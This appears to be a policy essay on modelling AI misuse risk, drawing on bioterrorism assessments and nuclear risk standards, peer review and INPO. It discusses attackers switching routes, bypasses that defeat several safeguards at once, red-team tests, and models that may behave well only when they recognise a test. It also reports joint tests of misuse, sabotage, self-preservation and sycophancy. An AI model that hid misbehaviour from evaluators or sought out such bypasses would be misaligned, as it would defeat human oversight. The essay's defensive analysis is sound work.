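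The department's 2006 bioterrorism assessment did assign such probabilities. It ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths, using a 17-stage event tree, and cited nuclear risk studies as its basis. Experts gave a probability for each choice that terrorists would make, such as the agent and the target. In 2008 a National Research Council committee published a highly critical review. One chapter, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, points out that the model's probability of terrorists choosing an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that the agent was much more effective than they had thought. The committee wanted the analysis to produce such probabilities instead of taking them as inputs.

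The reviewers also found plain errors. If one attack has succeeded and each further attack has a 90 percent chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks before the authorities stop the attackers is 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and the replacement it proposed gave 91. The department also scaled the agents' risks to add up to 1, so a defence that cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any of the scaled figures.

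Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the committee, summarised the criticism for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They argued that experts using this method before September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and the choice of planes as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is not the committee's best argument, because every scenario in a detailed event tree has a small probability, which does no harm if analysts add up all the scenarios. The more serious problem is that the probabilities stay fixed when the defences change.

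In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic models of terrorism risk. They argued that expected consequences are still a useful first indicator of that risk, and that the models can help if analysts also model the attacker's choice. In their view, every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or an engineered system.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the attacker may know something different. In one of their examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 by defending against only that attack, or to 200,000 for either attack by defending against both. A conventional model predicts attack B, so a defender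 who relied on it would defend only against B. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will try A if it would not, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000. Relying on the conventional model therefore leads to the worse choice, even if the attacker never sees the model.

Brown and Cox object to using a single set of probabilities when the defender does not know what the attacker will find out, but they do not claim that analysts cannot model attackers. They recommend considering every set of probabilities that fits the known facts and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case.

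On AI misuse, Brown and Cox have the stronger argument, because an attacker can often check cheaply whether an AI model will help before spending money on anything else, like the attacker who investigates B first. Ezell and colleagues' position is still reasonable for a rough comparison of threats, as long as nobody reuses the probabilities after a safeguard changes.

### How switching changes an estimate

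Suppose attackers can misuse an AI model by two routes, which succeed 1 percent and 5 percent of the time. The developer adds a safeguard to the second route that cuts its success rate to 0.5 percent, and later improves it further. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Average if attackers always split evenly | Average if all attackers take the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
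| No new safeguard | 1% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| New safeguard on route 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% |
| Improved safeguard on route 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 1% |

A risk model with a fixed even split predicts that 0.75 percent of attempts will succeed after the first change. If attackers switch to route 1, the figure is 1 percent, a third higher. The safeguard was still worth adding. However, the later improvement does nothing against attackers who switch, even though the risk falls by about another quarter in the fixed model. The developer should have worked on route 1 instead.

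If each attacker tries one route once, the average success rate cannot be higher than that of the best route, so a reviewer can use the best route's rate as an upper limit without knowing how many attackers choose each route. But the limit covers only the routes on the developer's list, and it does not hold if attackers can try again. An attacker who tries both routes after the first change succeeds about 1.5 percent of the time if the attempts are independent. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, give a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

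*Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists ways to adapt besides switching routes, including hiding from a defence, attacking it directly and tolerating its effects. For example, a criminal group might accept that a developer will keep closing its accounts and treat new ones as a business expense. A risk model that assumed closing an account ends the attack would then be wrong, even if its estimate of how often the developer closes accounts was correct.

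### Why AI misuse is especially hard to model

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that existing cyber risk frameworks were built for human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. Murray and colleagues call their mapping from benchmark scores to risk "static". The estimate rises when an AI model scores higher, but for a given score it stays the same whatever attackers have learned. At least three kinds of change could make such an estimate wrong.

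The number of attackers can depend on the model's reputation. Suppose a model faces 200 misuse attempts a year and 1 percent succeed, for two successes. A new safeguard halves the success rate, and its reputation deters half the attackers, so the developer now expects 0.5 successes a year. If the other 100 attempts move to a competitor's model and 1 percent succeed there, the total across both companies is 1.5. A reviewer who looks only at the first developer would see a fourfold improvement, although total successes fell by only a quarter. Reputation can also attract attackers. If reports of a weakness drew 1,000 attempts a year, the safeguarded model would have five successes even if the success rate stayed at 0.5 percent.

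Publishing a risk report can change what attackers do. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who tries whichever attack the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking self-fulfilling. They also point out that credible information about defences can deter attackers, an effect that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for safety systems does not include. A developer should therefore give the reviewer its estimate for each route, but publish only evidence that does not help attackers identify the weakest one.

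A way around a safeguard, or bypass, can also spread once somebody finds it. Suppose attempts normally succeed 0.1 percent of the time, but succeed 20 percent of the time while a bypass is known and still open. If the bypass stays open for 18 days of the year and attempts are spread evenly, the annual average is about 1.1 percent, eleven times the normal rate. If the developer closes it in two days, the average is about 0.2 percent. If it stays open for 18 days and half of the year's attackers wait to make their attempts then, the average is about 10 percent. How quickly a developer discovers and closes a bypass can therefore matter more than the failure rate in a test before release. A reviewer should ask for records of past repairs, including when each weakness first appeared, because a developer may not notice a weakness until much later.

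One bypass can defeat several safeguards. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests, only 0.1 percent get past all three. But if 2 percent of attackers know a way past all three at once, about 2.1 percent of requests succeed. Such a bypass is a shared cause of failure that attackers deliberately look for. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards should have to show that testers free to attack the whole system could not find such a bypass.

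### The options open to a reviewer

#### Risk conditional on an attempt

The reviewer can leave out the frequency of attacks and assess only what happens if somebody attempts one. For bioterrorism, a National Research Council committee advised the Department of Homeland Security to drop the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks from its risk assessment. Leaving out the frequency removes a number that nobody can estimate well and keeps attention on the safeguards, which the developer controls.

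An estimate of damage per attempt leaves out part of AI's effect. In the earlier illustration of AI-assisted attacks, annual damage rose 3.6-fold, but damage per attempt only doubled. The remaining 1.8-fold increase came from more groups making more attempts. Murray and colleagues likewise found that all four of their factors, including the number of attackers, contributed to the increase in risk across their cyber scenarios. Reviewers also cannot use an estimate per attempt to tell whether a developer meets a limit on harm per year.

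This approach also depends partly on the attacker's decisions. Brown and Cox point out that attackers who wait until their chances are good succeed more often when they attack. In the bypass example, the success rate per attempt is 0.1 percent for an attacker who attacks on an ordinary day and 20 percent for one who waits. The developer has to state which attacker its estimate describes.

#### Game-theoretic models

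These models calculate the attacker's best response to each possible defence. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out several versions. In one, the defender invests in protection, the attacker observes it and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The analyst looks for the investment that minimizes expected damage when the attacker responds this way.

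This option is the most useful for deciding where to put the next safeguard. In the two-route example, such a model would show that further work on route 2 is wasted. The result is also conservative, because an attacker with different goals would do no more damage than the model predicts.

That caution depends on the model including every available attack, and an attacker may know a route that the developer has not listed. The model can also be too pessimistic about ordinary criminals, who may use whatever tool they know. The committee did not know how long the fully game-theoretic version would take to compute for problems of realistic size. A reviewer would probably have to accept a small model with a few routes and types of attacker, and check whether changing the attackers' goals changes its recommendations.

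#### A defined adversary

An AI regulator could test protections against misuse the way nuclear regulators test protections against sabotage, by defining an attacker, hiring testers to play that role, and requiring the developer to stop them. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale of cyber attackers, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. A regulator could choose a level and specify the team's size, skills, budget, time and access. It would also have to define a successful attack, such as getting useful help from the model with a specified harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

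This approach doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks happen, and it tests adaptation directly because human testers change their plans when something fails. It would also test every developer against the same adversary.

However, a pass is weaker evidence than it seems. If the attacking team has a 20 percent chance of success in each exercise, the developer will pass a single exercise 80 percent of the time and three in a row about half the time. A pass also does not show whether the defences would stop attackers stronger than the defined one, and developers may prepare for the test and neglect other defences. The committee considered red teaming, in which people play the attackers, a relatively cheap way to learn what defenders have overlooked, but noted that it does not directly show which defence to invest in. An AI regulator would also need to repeat the test far more often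 than every three years, because someone could find a bypass the day after a pass and make the result worthless.

#### A mixture

A reviewer can combine these methods, using each for what it does well. The regulator defines the adversary, and the tests provide a success rate per attempt. The developer then calculates how many attempts a year would exceed the limit on harm, instead of predicting how many there will be.

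Suppose the regulator tolerates one successful attack a year, and one of 20 independent test teams succeeds. That suggests a success rate of 5 percent, so the developer would reach the limit at 20 attempts a year. But with only 20 tests, the true rate could be as high as 25 percent, and four attempts would be enough. If law enforcement and the developer's records suggest that hundreds of groups are interested, the reviewer can reject the estimate without knowing the exact number. If they suggest only one or two, the reviewer should still ask how many more the release might attract. A small game-theoretic model can then help decide which route to protect next.

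Combining the methods takes more staff and testing than using any one of them, and their results may conflict. A developer could pass the exercise while real attackers are succeeding, according to its own records, or fail against a kind of adversary that nobody has seen. The regulator should decide before the tests which result takes priority, so that the developer cannot choose the most favourable one afterwards. Evidence of real attackers succeeding should normally override a pass. The regulator should also require a repair after a failed exercise, even if the estimated number of attackers is low, because that number is the least certain part of the estimate and could rise as soon as other people learn what the testers found.

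## Writing a standard with capability categories

Two reviewers who check the same risk model may ask different questions and reach different verdicts. Nuclear reviewers largely avoid this by working from a written standard, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish jointly.

### How the nuclear standard is built

The NRC's 2020 guide endorses the standard's 2009 edition, which has ten parts. The first contains general rules, and most of the others cover one hazard group each, such as fires or earthquakes. Within a part, the requirements are grouped by the technical elements of a PRA, such as initiating event analysis. Each element has a few high-level requirements, which state its aims in general terms and apply to every risk model. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements, which are the specific items that reviewers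 check.

Advice on how to meet the requirements comes from other documents. For example, EPRI (2013), the utilities' research body, drew on the results of peer reviews in its guidelines on analysing failure data. An analyst can therefore adopt a better method without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

Some decisions need a deeper analysis than others, so many supporting requirements come in several versions, called capability categories. A higher category calls for more detail, more data from the plant itself and a more realistic account of how the plant would respond. A risk model can reach Category II on one requirement and only Category I on another, so it has no overall category.

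The 2009 edition has three categories. The NRC equates Category II with current good practice and expects it to be enough for most applications. ASME and ANS removed Category III in the 2022 edition. The foreword to ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) explains that Category II already required refined, realistic analysis of whatever contributes most to the risk, and that a standard of minimum requirements does not need to go further. The 2024 edition made only minor changes, so two categories remain.

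A requirement labelled QU-A3 in the 2009 edition shows how the categories differ. It concerns the calculation of core damage frequency:

- In Category I, the analyst may combine single values for each probability.
- In Category II, the analyst estimates the mean and, where it makes a significant difference, allows for correlated uncertainty.
- In Category III, the analyst calculates the mean by carrying full probability distributions through the model.

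Suppose, for illustration, that an accident requires two valves of the same type to fail, and the best single estimate of each valve's failure probability is 1 percent. A Category I calculation gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. But if the data make failure rates of 0.2 percent and 1.8 percent equally likely for this type of valve, the mean probability of losing both is (0.002² + 0.018²)/2 = 1.64 × 10⁻⁴, which is 64 percent higher. The difference would seldom matter to an operator deciding which equipment to inspect first, but it could matter a great deal if the plant's result were just under one of the NRC's limits.

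### Endorsement with exceptions

The NRC does not have to accept the engineering societies' standard, so its staff take a position on each requirement. They may have no objection, add a clarification where the wording is unclear, or add a qualification where they have a technical concern.

In the part on floods, for instance, the 2009 edition allowed a Category II analysis to leave out some of the ways water can damage equipment if it noted the omission. In its qualification, the NRC requires at least a qualitative assessment of those omitted effects. The standard also required analysts to collect data on repairs to broken equipment, but not to estimate the probability that a repair would come too late, so the NRC added that requirement. The NRC also changed "should" to "shall" in the standard's provision on using outside experts.

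Standards for less familiar kinds of analysis often begin with a trial period. According to the NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*, the agency's trial guide for new kinds of reactor endorses a PRA standard that ASME and ANS issued in February 2021. Applicants can use the standard during the trial, but the NRC has not taken a final position and can change its guidance as it gains experience. After the trial, the NRC plans to issue a draft guide and invite comments again before finalizing it.

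Trials can last a long time. ASME's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2024) replaced a trial version from 2014. The standard for reactors that are shut down took more than a decade to reach the trial stage. Wakefield, who chaired the group drafting it, reports in *2018 Status of "Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment"* (2018) that ballots in 2005, 2008, 2009 and 2013 all failed, and that the volunteer drafters had to answer more than 1,000 comments. Wakefield saw the number of comments partly as a sign that specialists disagreed about whether they needed such a standard and what it should cover.

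The trial was still worthwhile, because it exposed requirements that analysts did not know how to meet. One was to identify and quantify human errors that start an accident during shutdown, but they had no accepted method for this and no public record of past errors. The first edition of an AI standard would probably contain many such requirements.

### The warning of July 2000

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent expert advisers, reviewed the final draft of ASME's first PRA standard, which appeared in 2002. In *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), the committee warned that any argument for accepting a PRA "simply because it meets the Standard would not be valid".

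ASME was better known for design standards, which tell engineers how to build something. The committee pointed out that the PRA standard differed from these, that PRAs of widely varying quality could meet it, and that a PRA's quality depended on the decision it was used for.

The committee still expected the standard to give operators and NRC staff a common language and help them find the weak parts of a PRA early. But staff would have to judge each case themselves. The committee also asked ASME to delete a section that matched categories to particular regulatory uses, because readers might conclude that a model in the right category was automatically good enough.

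### A draft standard for AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats measurements of an AI model's capabilities as an input to a risk model rather than its result. Evidence about capabilities is therefore only one of ten technical elements in the proposal below.

| Proposed element | What the analysis has to establish | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
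|---|---|---|
| System description | Channels, tools, permissions and safeguards, including internal use | Plant operating states |
| Scenario search | How harm could begin, and which scenarios to leave out | Initiating event analysis |
| Harm definitions | Which outcomes count, and from what size | Definition of core damage |
| Pathway analysis | The steps that lead to the harm | Accident sequence analysis |
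| Safeguard effectiveness | How often safeguards fail, separately and together | Systems analysis |
| Staff error | Mistakes that disable a safeguard or hide its failure | Human reliability analysis |
| Capability evidence | How much uplift the model gives | Parameter estimation |
| Expert elicitation | Probabilities that nobody has measured | General rules on expert judgement |
| Attacker behaviour | How attackers respond to safeguards | None |
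| Quantification | Totals, ranges and errors that move together | Quantification |

The sample requirements below say "grade" instead of "capability category", because "capability" in AI usually means what a model can do. They follow several of the drafting rules that Wakefield lists for the nuclear standards. Drafters may not use vague phrases such as "reasonably complete identification", and even the lowest category must include a requirement. Only high-level requirements use the word "shall", and supporting requirements are written as instructions. All figures in the samples are illustrative.

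#### Scenario search

High-level requirement: The analysis shall identify the ways in which the AI system could cause or contribute to each defined harm.

- Grade 1: List every channel through which people or programs use the model, including tests, contractors' work and internal agents. Check that these channels account for at least 99 percent of the computing that the model used in the past 90 days. Compare the scenarios with all incidents that AI developers have disclosed in the past two years, and add a scenario for any incident that fits none of them.
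- Grade 2: Meet Grade 1. Search for scenarios once by starting from the system's abilities and tools, and again by starting from the failure of each safeguard. Record an upper estimate of the risk from every scenario left out. Together, these estimates may not exceed 5 percent of the total risk.
- Grade 3: Meet Grade 2. Have a second team, which has not seen the first team's list, make its own search. Use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many scenarios both teams missed, and add an allowance for them to the total risk.

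Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose the first team finds 40 scenarios, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all scenarios, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the same obscure scenarios. The calculation also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing scenarios are, so the developer still has to justify the size of the allowance.

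#### Elicitation quality

High-level requirement: Every probability that rests on judgement shall be traceable to a recorded question, the evidence the experts saw and their reasons.

- Grade 1: Ask at least three specialists, including at least one who does not work for the developer. Write down exactly what the question refers to and in which units. Record each specialist's best estimate, 90 percent range and reasons before the specialists see one another's answers.
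- Grade 2: Meet Grade 1 with at least six specialists, half of whom have no financial ties to the developer. Give each of them ten test questions from the same field with known answers. If fewer than 80 percent of the panel's ranges contain the right answer, widen its ranges on the real questions by the factor that would have brought the test result up to 90 percent. Report answers from simulated experts separately, and do not use the model under assessment to produce them.
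- Grade 3: Meet Grade 2. Put every question that could change the conclusion to a second panel with different members. If the two panels' answers lead to different conclusions, use the less favourable answer.

The Grade 1 rule on wording is meant to prevent mistakes like the one the simulated experts made about ransom payments. The Grade 2 test questions check whether the specialists are overconfident, in line with Touzet and colleagues' call for elicitation with calibration. If six specialists answer ten questions each, about 54 of their 60 ranges should contain the right answer. If only 39 do, the panel has scored 65 percent and its other ranges are probably too narrow as well. Suitable test questions may be hard to find for biological weapons, and a specialist who does well on questions about the past may still misjudge a new AI model.

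#### Safeguard effectiveness

High-level requirement: The failure rate assigned to each safeguard shall reflect how it performs in actual use against people trying to defeat it.

- Grade 1: For every channel, produce a log from the past 30 days that shows the safeguard in operation. Test the safeguard on at least 300 dangerous requests that differ in substance as well as in wording. Use the upper 95 percent confidence limit as its failure rate.
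- Grades 2 and 3: Meet Grade 1. Have people who did not build the safeguards attack all of them together for at least 500 hours, with freedom to change their approach. Multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards only if the testers found no way to defeat several at once. Stage at least three harmless bypasses without warning the monitoring team, and base the assumed repair time on the slowest response.

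A safeguard that stops all 300 requests would still get a failure rate of 1 percent. The log is meant to catch failures like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but it can do so only if the list includes the channel. Grades 2 and 3 are identical because any attacker can try to defeat a model's safeguards once the model is public, whatever the developer claims about total risk. The nuclear standards also sometimes use the same text for two categories.

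### Which grade for which decision

As in the nuclear standard, the necessary grade can differ from one requirement to the next.

| Decision | Scenario search | Elicitation quality | Safeguard effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two safeguards | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
| Deploying a model | Grade 2 | Grade 2 | Grade 2 |
| Claiming that risk is below a threshold | Grade 3 | Grade 3 | Grade 3 |

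A rough estimate of the number of attackers can be good enough for a ranking, but weak tests of the safeguards are not. A claim about a threshold depends on the total, so a missing scenario or an overconfident panel could make it false.

Deployment falls in between because the decision doesn't have to depend on the estimate alone. Touzet and colleagues compared five other fields, including aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with fixed safety requirements. A developer that could not reach Grade 3 for loss of control could still ask to deploy a model if it accepted strict limits on what the model can access.

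ASME dropped its third category because Category II already represented good practice in an experienced profession. That reason does not yet apply to AI, since few developers could fully meet even Grade 2 today. Grade 3 would set out what a claim about total risk requires, and a regulator could reject such claims until a developer meets it.

The objection that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised in 2000 could also be raised against this table. A regulator should therefore treat the grades as minimums. If an application misses any grade, the regulator could return it without a full review, but it would still have to examine an application that meets every grade.

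### Who could write it

In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the AI Act, including one on risk management. These standards concern "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, not catastrophic risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The committee missed its first deadline, in April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC later shortened their procedures so that it could finish the most important standards by late 2026. CEN and CENELEC also have the clearest legal route to a standard for general-purpose models, because the Act lets developers of these models rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard is available. The European Commission can also recognise a standard with restrictions, much as the NRC endorses one with exceptions.

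The international bodies ISO and IEC also share an AI committee. In 2023 it published guidance on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI systems. It has since been working on standards for testing AI. Auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, but a company with sound procedures may still have a poor risk model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its drafts on managing the risk of misuse of powerful AI models are the closest in subject to the requirements above. In early 2026 it issued a draft on benchmark evaluations of language models and began work on standards for AI agents. NIST is not a regulator, and no US agency has a role in AI comparable to the NRC's, so it is unclear who would endorse the finished standard.

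The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published technical reports on capability testing, safeguards and outside assessments. It has the best access to people who have built such risk models, but its members are the companies the standard would bind.

The most practical arrangement would probably be for the Forum's members to contribute methods and test cases to a committee under CEN and CENELEC or ISO and IEC, whose rules provide for public comment and outside participation. The committee could publish the standard's first edition for trial use, and the European Commission could decide which parts to recognise.

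### Objections

Nuclear experience partly supports the fear that a standard would freeze immature methods. In 2020 the NRC was still endorsing an edition from 2009, and an AI developer might release dozens of models in eleven years. ASME and ANS have tried to reduce this problem by leaving the choice of method open and, in the 2022 edition, adding a section on how to judge newly developed methods. The NRC has also become faster. *Closeout of Action Plan for Enhancing the Agency Codes and Standards Program* (Araguas, 2026) describes two ways the agency can issue an endorsement in final form straight away, one with 30 days for comments afterwards and one without any.

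Both routes are for changes that the NRC expects to attract little comment, and AI requirements would seldom fit that description. It would be more useful to have every figure in the standard, such as the 300 requests, expire after a year unless the committee renewed it. The objection is strong against fixed methods and figures, but much weaker against a rule that developers must record the question they asked their experts, because that rule will remain sensible whatever methods they use.

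Industry could also dominate the committee. ASME states that the committee behind the nuclear standard was balanced, but about half of the 33 people on the roster in the ASME document (excluding the secretary and contributing members) worked for companies that run or design reactors or for those companies' joint organisations. Three of these worked for Westinghouse. One person on the roster worked for the NRC, and the roster lists no advocacy group. In AI, a handful of developers employ most of the people with relevant experience, so the imbalance could be worse.

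Endorsing a standard with exceptions partly offsets industry's influence on it. The NRC tightened the flood requirement and added the missing one on repairs, even though industry held a large share of the committee's seats. This works only if the regulator's staff know enough to notice a weak requirement. An AI committee could also limit developers to a third of the votes and reserve seats for independent evaluators, security researchers and public health agencies. Developers would still have the most detailed knowledge, so the committee should publish its drafts and its reasons for rejecting outside comments.

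Finally, developers and reviewers may check off requirements instead of thinking about the risk. The NRC saw this danger in the standard's rules for peer review, which seemed to describe only an audit against the requirements, so it added that reviewers must also assess whether the model's assumptions are appropriate. An AI standard could include the same rule and require each developer to give the strongest reasons to think its risk estimate is too low.

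Such rules make box-ticking harder, but no list of requirements can prevent it altogether. A developer could satisfy all three sample requirements at the highest grade and still badly underestimate the risk of loss of control, because none of them covers whether the model behaved well only when it recognised a test. The committee could add this check to the next edition, but until then reviewers would have to think of it themselves.

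## Organising peer review between competing developers

A written standard is only useful if competent people apply it. In the nuclear industry, many of those people work for other plant operators. AI developers could similarly check one another's risk models, but they compete much more directly than nuclear operators do.

### How a nuclear peer review works

Nuclear peer reviews follow NEI 17-07, a procedure written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation. The NRC endorsed the August 2019 revision. An earlier draft that NEI sent to the NRC (Anderson, 2018) sets out the steps and includes critical comments from the agency's staff.

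The operator first assesses its own PRA. For each supporting requirement, it states which capability category it claims to meet, why, and which documents support the claim. It should finish this before requesting a review, because reviewers who have to search for documents may run out of time.

An organising body then arranges the review, often an owners' group, which is an association of companies that run similar reactors. A full review needs at least five people, and preferably no more than eight, from other operators, reactor suppliers and contractors. The leader should have at least ten years of experience with nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The other members should have at least five years in the nuclear field, including three in PRA or the area they will review, and should have helped to build or manage a PRA of the same type. The team leader and the operator choose the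 members together, and the operator has the final say.

Reviewers may not assess their own work. The NRC also advises against having them review work that they supervised, or that their direct supervisor did or supervised. A reviewer can still come from another plant owned by the same company, or be a contractor who is doing other work for the operator. NEI reasons that it is hard to find reviewers who are both completely independent and expert enough.

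Each reviewer spends about one working week reading the documents, and the team then spends a week at the plant. It meets on Sunday evening to agree on how to apply the standard. On Monday the operator's analysts present the PRA, and some of the reviewers walk through the plant. The team examines the details until Friday, when it presents its preliminary results. It reports its concerns to the operator every day and can ask the analysts to rerun the PRA with different assumptions. For new kinds of reactor, NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020) recommends two to eight reviewers and allows up to about four weeks of work before the week on site. A team of six would therefore need about 12 person-weeks for an existing plant and up to 30 for a new design.

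Two or three reviewers propose a category for each supporting requirement, and the whole team settles it by consensus. A PRA can still meet a requirement if it has a few isolated mistakes. For example, if two of a PRA's 40 fault trees omitted shared causes of failure by oversight, the requirement would count as met, but the reviewers would write up the two mistakes. If 30 fault trees had the same omission, the requirement would not be met.

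For each problem, the reviewers record which requirement it concerns, why it matters and a possible solution. A "finding" is a defect that the operator has to address to make the PRA technically adequate, while a "suggestion" is optional. The operator comments on a draft of the report, and the final version is normally confidential.

#### Closing a finding

An operator can have a finding closed by a new peer review, by the NRC, or by an independent assessment. In an independent assessment, two qualified reviewers usually examine each finding. The operator sends them its correction and the supporting evidence at least two weeks before they visit. They check that the correction is in the PRA itself and sample other parts of the PRA for the same error. A finding that they consider only partially closed still counts as open when the operator applies to the NRC.

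Once a finding is closed, the operator no longer has to mention it in applications, although the NRC can audit the decision to close it. If a finding is still open, the operator must evaluate how it affects each application.

An NRC working group reported that, before this process existed, some operators responded to findings only by noting that they disagreed. Disputes continued after the process was introduced. At a July 2019 meeting, industry representatives objected to NRC staff's interpretation that operators had to close findings against the 2009 edition of the standard, even if the original review had used an older one. The question of which edition applies would come up much more often with an AI standard that changed every year, so the standard should answer it from the start.

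#### What NRC staff criticised

The NRC comments on the 2018 draft show how a peer review can become too lenient. Staff had seen self-assessments that contained little more than the operator's own grades. They objected to letting operators choose to be reviewed against a lower category, because reviewers could then leave some weaknesses out of their findings. One comment describes résumés being updated after the NRC questioned a reviewer's qualifications, and the working group reported that such questions still arose occasionally.

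The draft let a reviewer record a dissenting opinion, but not as a finding, and called dissent "highly undesirable" from the operator's perspective. NRC staff replied that a failure to reach consensus should itself produce some kind of finding.

The criticism most relevant to AI came from an NRC commenter who had never seen reviewers admit that they could not understand a new method. Instead, reviewers would sometimes talk among themselves until they were convinced that they understood it. The NRC now expects a separate review of each new method, and under the 2019 procedure an operator may not rely on the method in an application while any finding against it is open. Since almost all AI risk modelling methods are new, an AI review would need this rule from the start.

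### Why nuclear operators help one another

American nuclear operators have rarely competed for the same customers, because for decades most were regional monopolies. Some now sell electricity in the same wholesale markets, but a competitor gains little by learning how often their pumps fail. AI developers, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers and recruit from the same small group of researchers. A reviewer who learned how a rival trains its models could bring very valuable information back to their own employer.

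Nuclear operators also share the consequences of an accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements on plants across the country. After Fukushima, Germany shut down eight of its reactors. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other". This is only partly true of AI developers. A catastrophe could bring restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure might send one company's customers to its competitors.

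American law gives the operators a direct financial reason to care about one another's plants. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. AI developers have no equivalent scheme, but a government could create one. Suppose that each developer had to pay $1 billion if a competitor's model caused a catastrophe, and that peer review cut the annual chance of this from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The review would save each of the others an expected $5 million a year, far more than the cost of lending a reviewer for five weeks. (These numbers are illustrative.)

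The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect how well each plant is run and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. These inspections are separate from the PRA peer reviews, which INPO does not run. INPO also works with the government, and helped prepare the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019).

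Peer pressure works better when a regulator backs it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The nearest AI counterpart to INPO, the Frontier Model Forum, has arranged for its members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it does not inspect or grade them.

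AI developers therefore meet only one of these four conditions, the shared consequences of an accident, and only in part. They might still agree to occasional exchanges, but a regular system would probably need a legal requirement.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released, and in August they published the results at the same time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the simulated scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

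The exercise shows that direct competitors can give each other access and publish unflattering results. But it tested only how AI models behave. A reviewer of OpenAI's risk model would also have needed to ask how many people would seek such instructions, whether other safeguards would stop them, and how much harm would follow. The companies did not grade each other against a common standard, and no independent reviewers checked afterwards whether either company had fixed the problems.

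It also depended on goodwill. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms of service that forbid using Claude to develop competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but a mandatory review could not depend on such an exception.

### Obstacles to a regular system

#### Secrets and dangerous information

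Reviewers can check most of a risk model from its scenarios, probabilities, expert interviews and safeguard tests, without seeing the AI model's weights or the details of its training. When they need confidential material, NEI's procedure for new reactors is a useful precedent. An operator may not withhold necessary information just because it is proprietary, but it can let reviewers see that information only on particular computers during the on-site week.

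Some information is dangerous whoever holds it. A biological risk model may describe which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and a safeguard test may contain a working bypass. If the bypass also works on models built by the reviewer's employer, the employer needs to know quickly, but the reviewer should not pass it on directly. An independent chair could warn all the affected developers at once, giving each only the details it needs to fix the problem.

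#### Competition law

Competition authorities generally accept cooperation on safety, but they are suspicious of competitors who exchange commercial plans or agree to limit what they sell. A review could easily reveal a release date, a price or the cost of running a model. If reviewers from three developers told a fourth not to release a product, that could also look like an agreement to delay it. So the reviewers should assess only the risk model and leave the decision on release to the developer or a regulator. A lawyer should check in advance what each reviewer will see, and the developers should ask the authorities for written guidance before the first review.

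#### Too few reviewers

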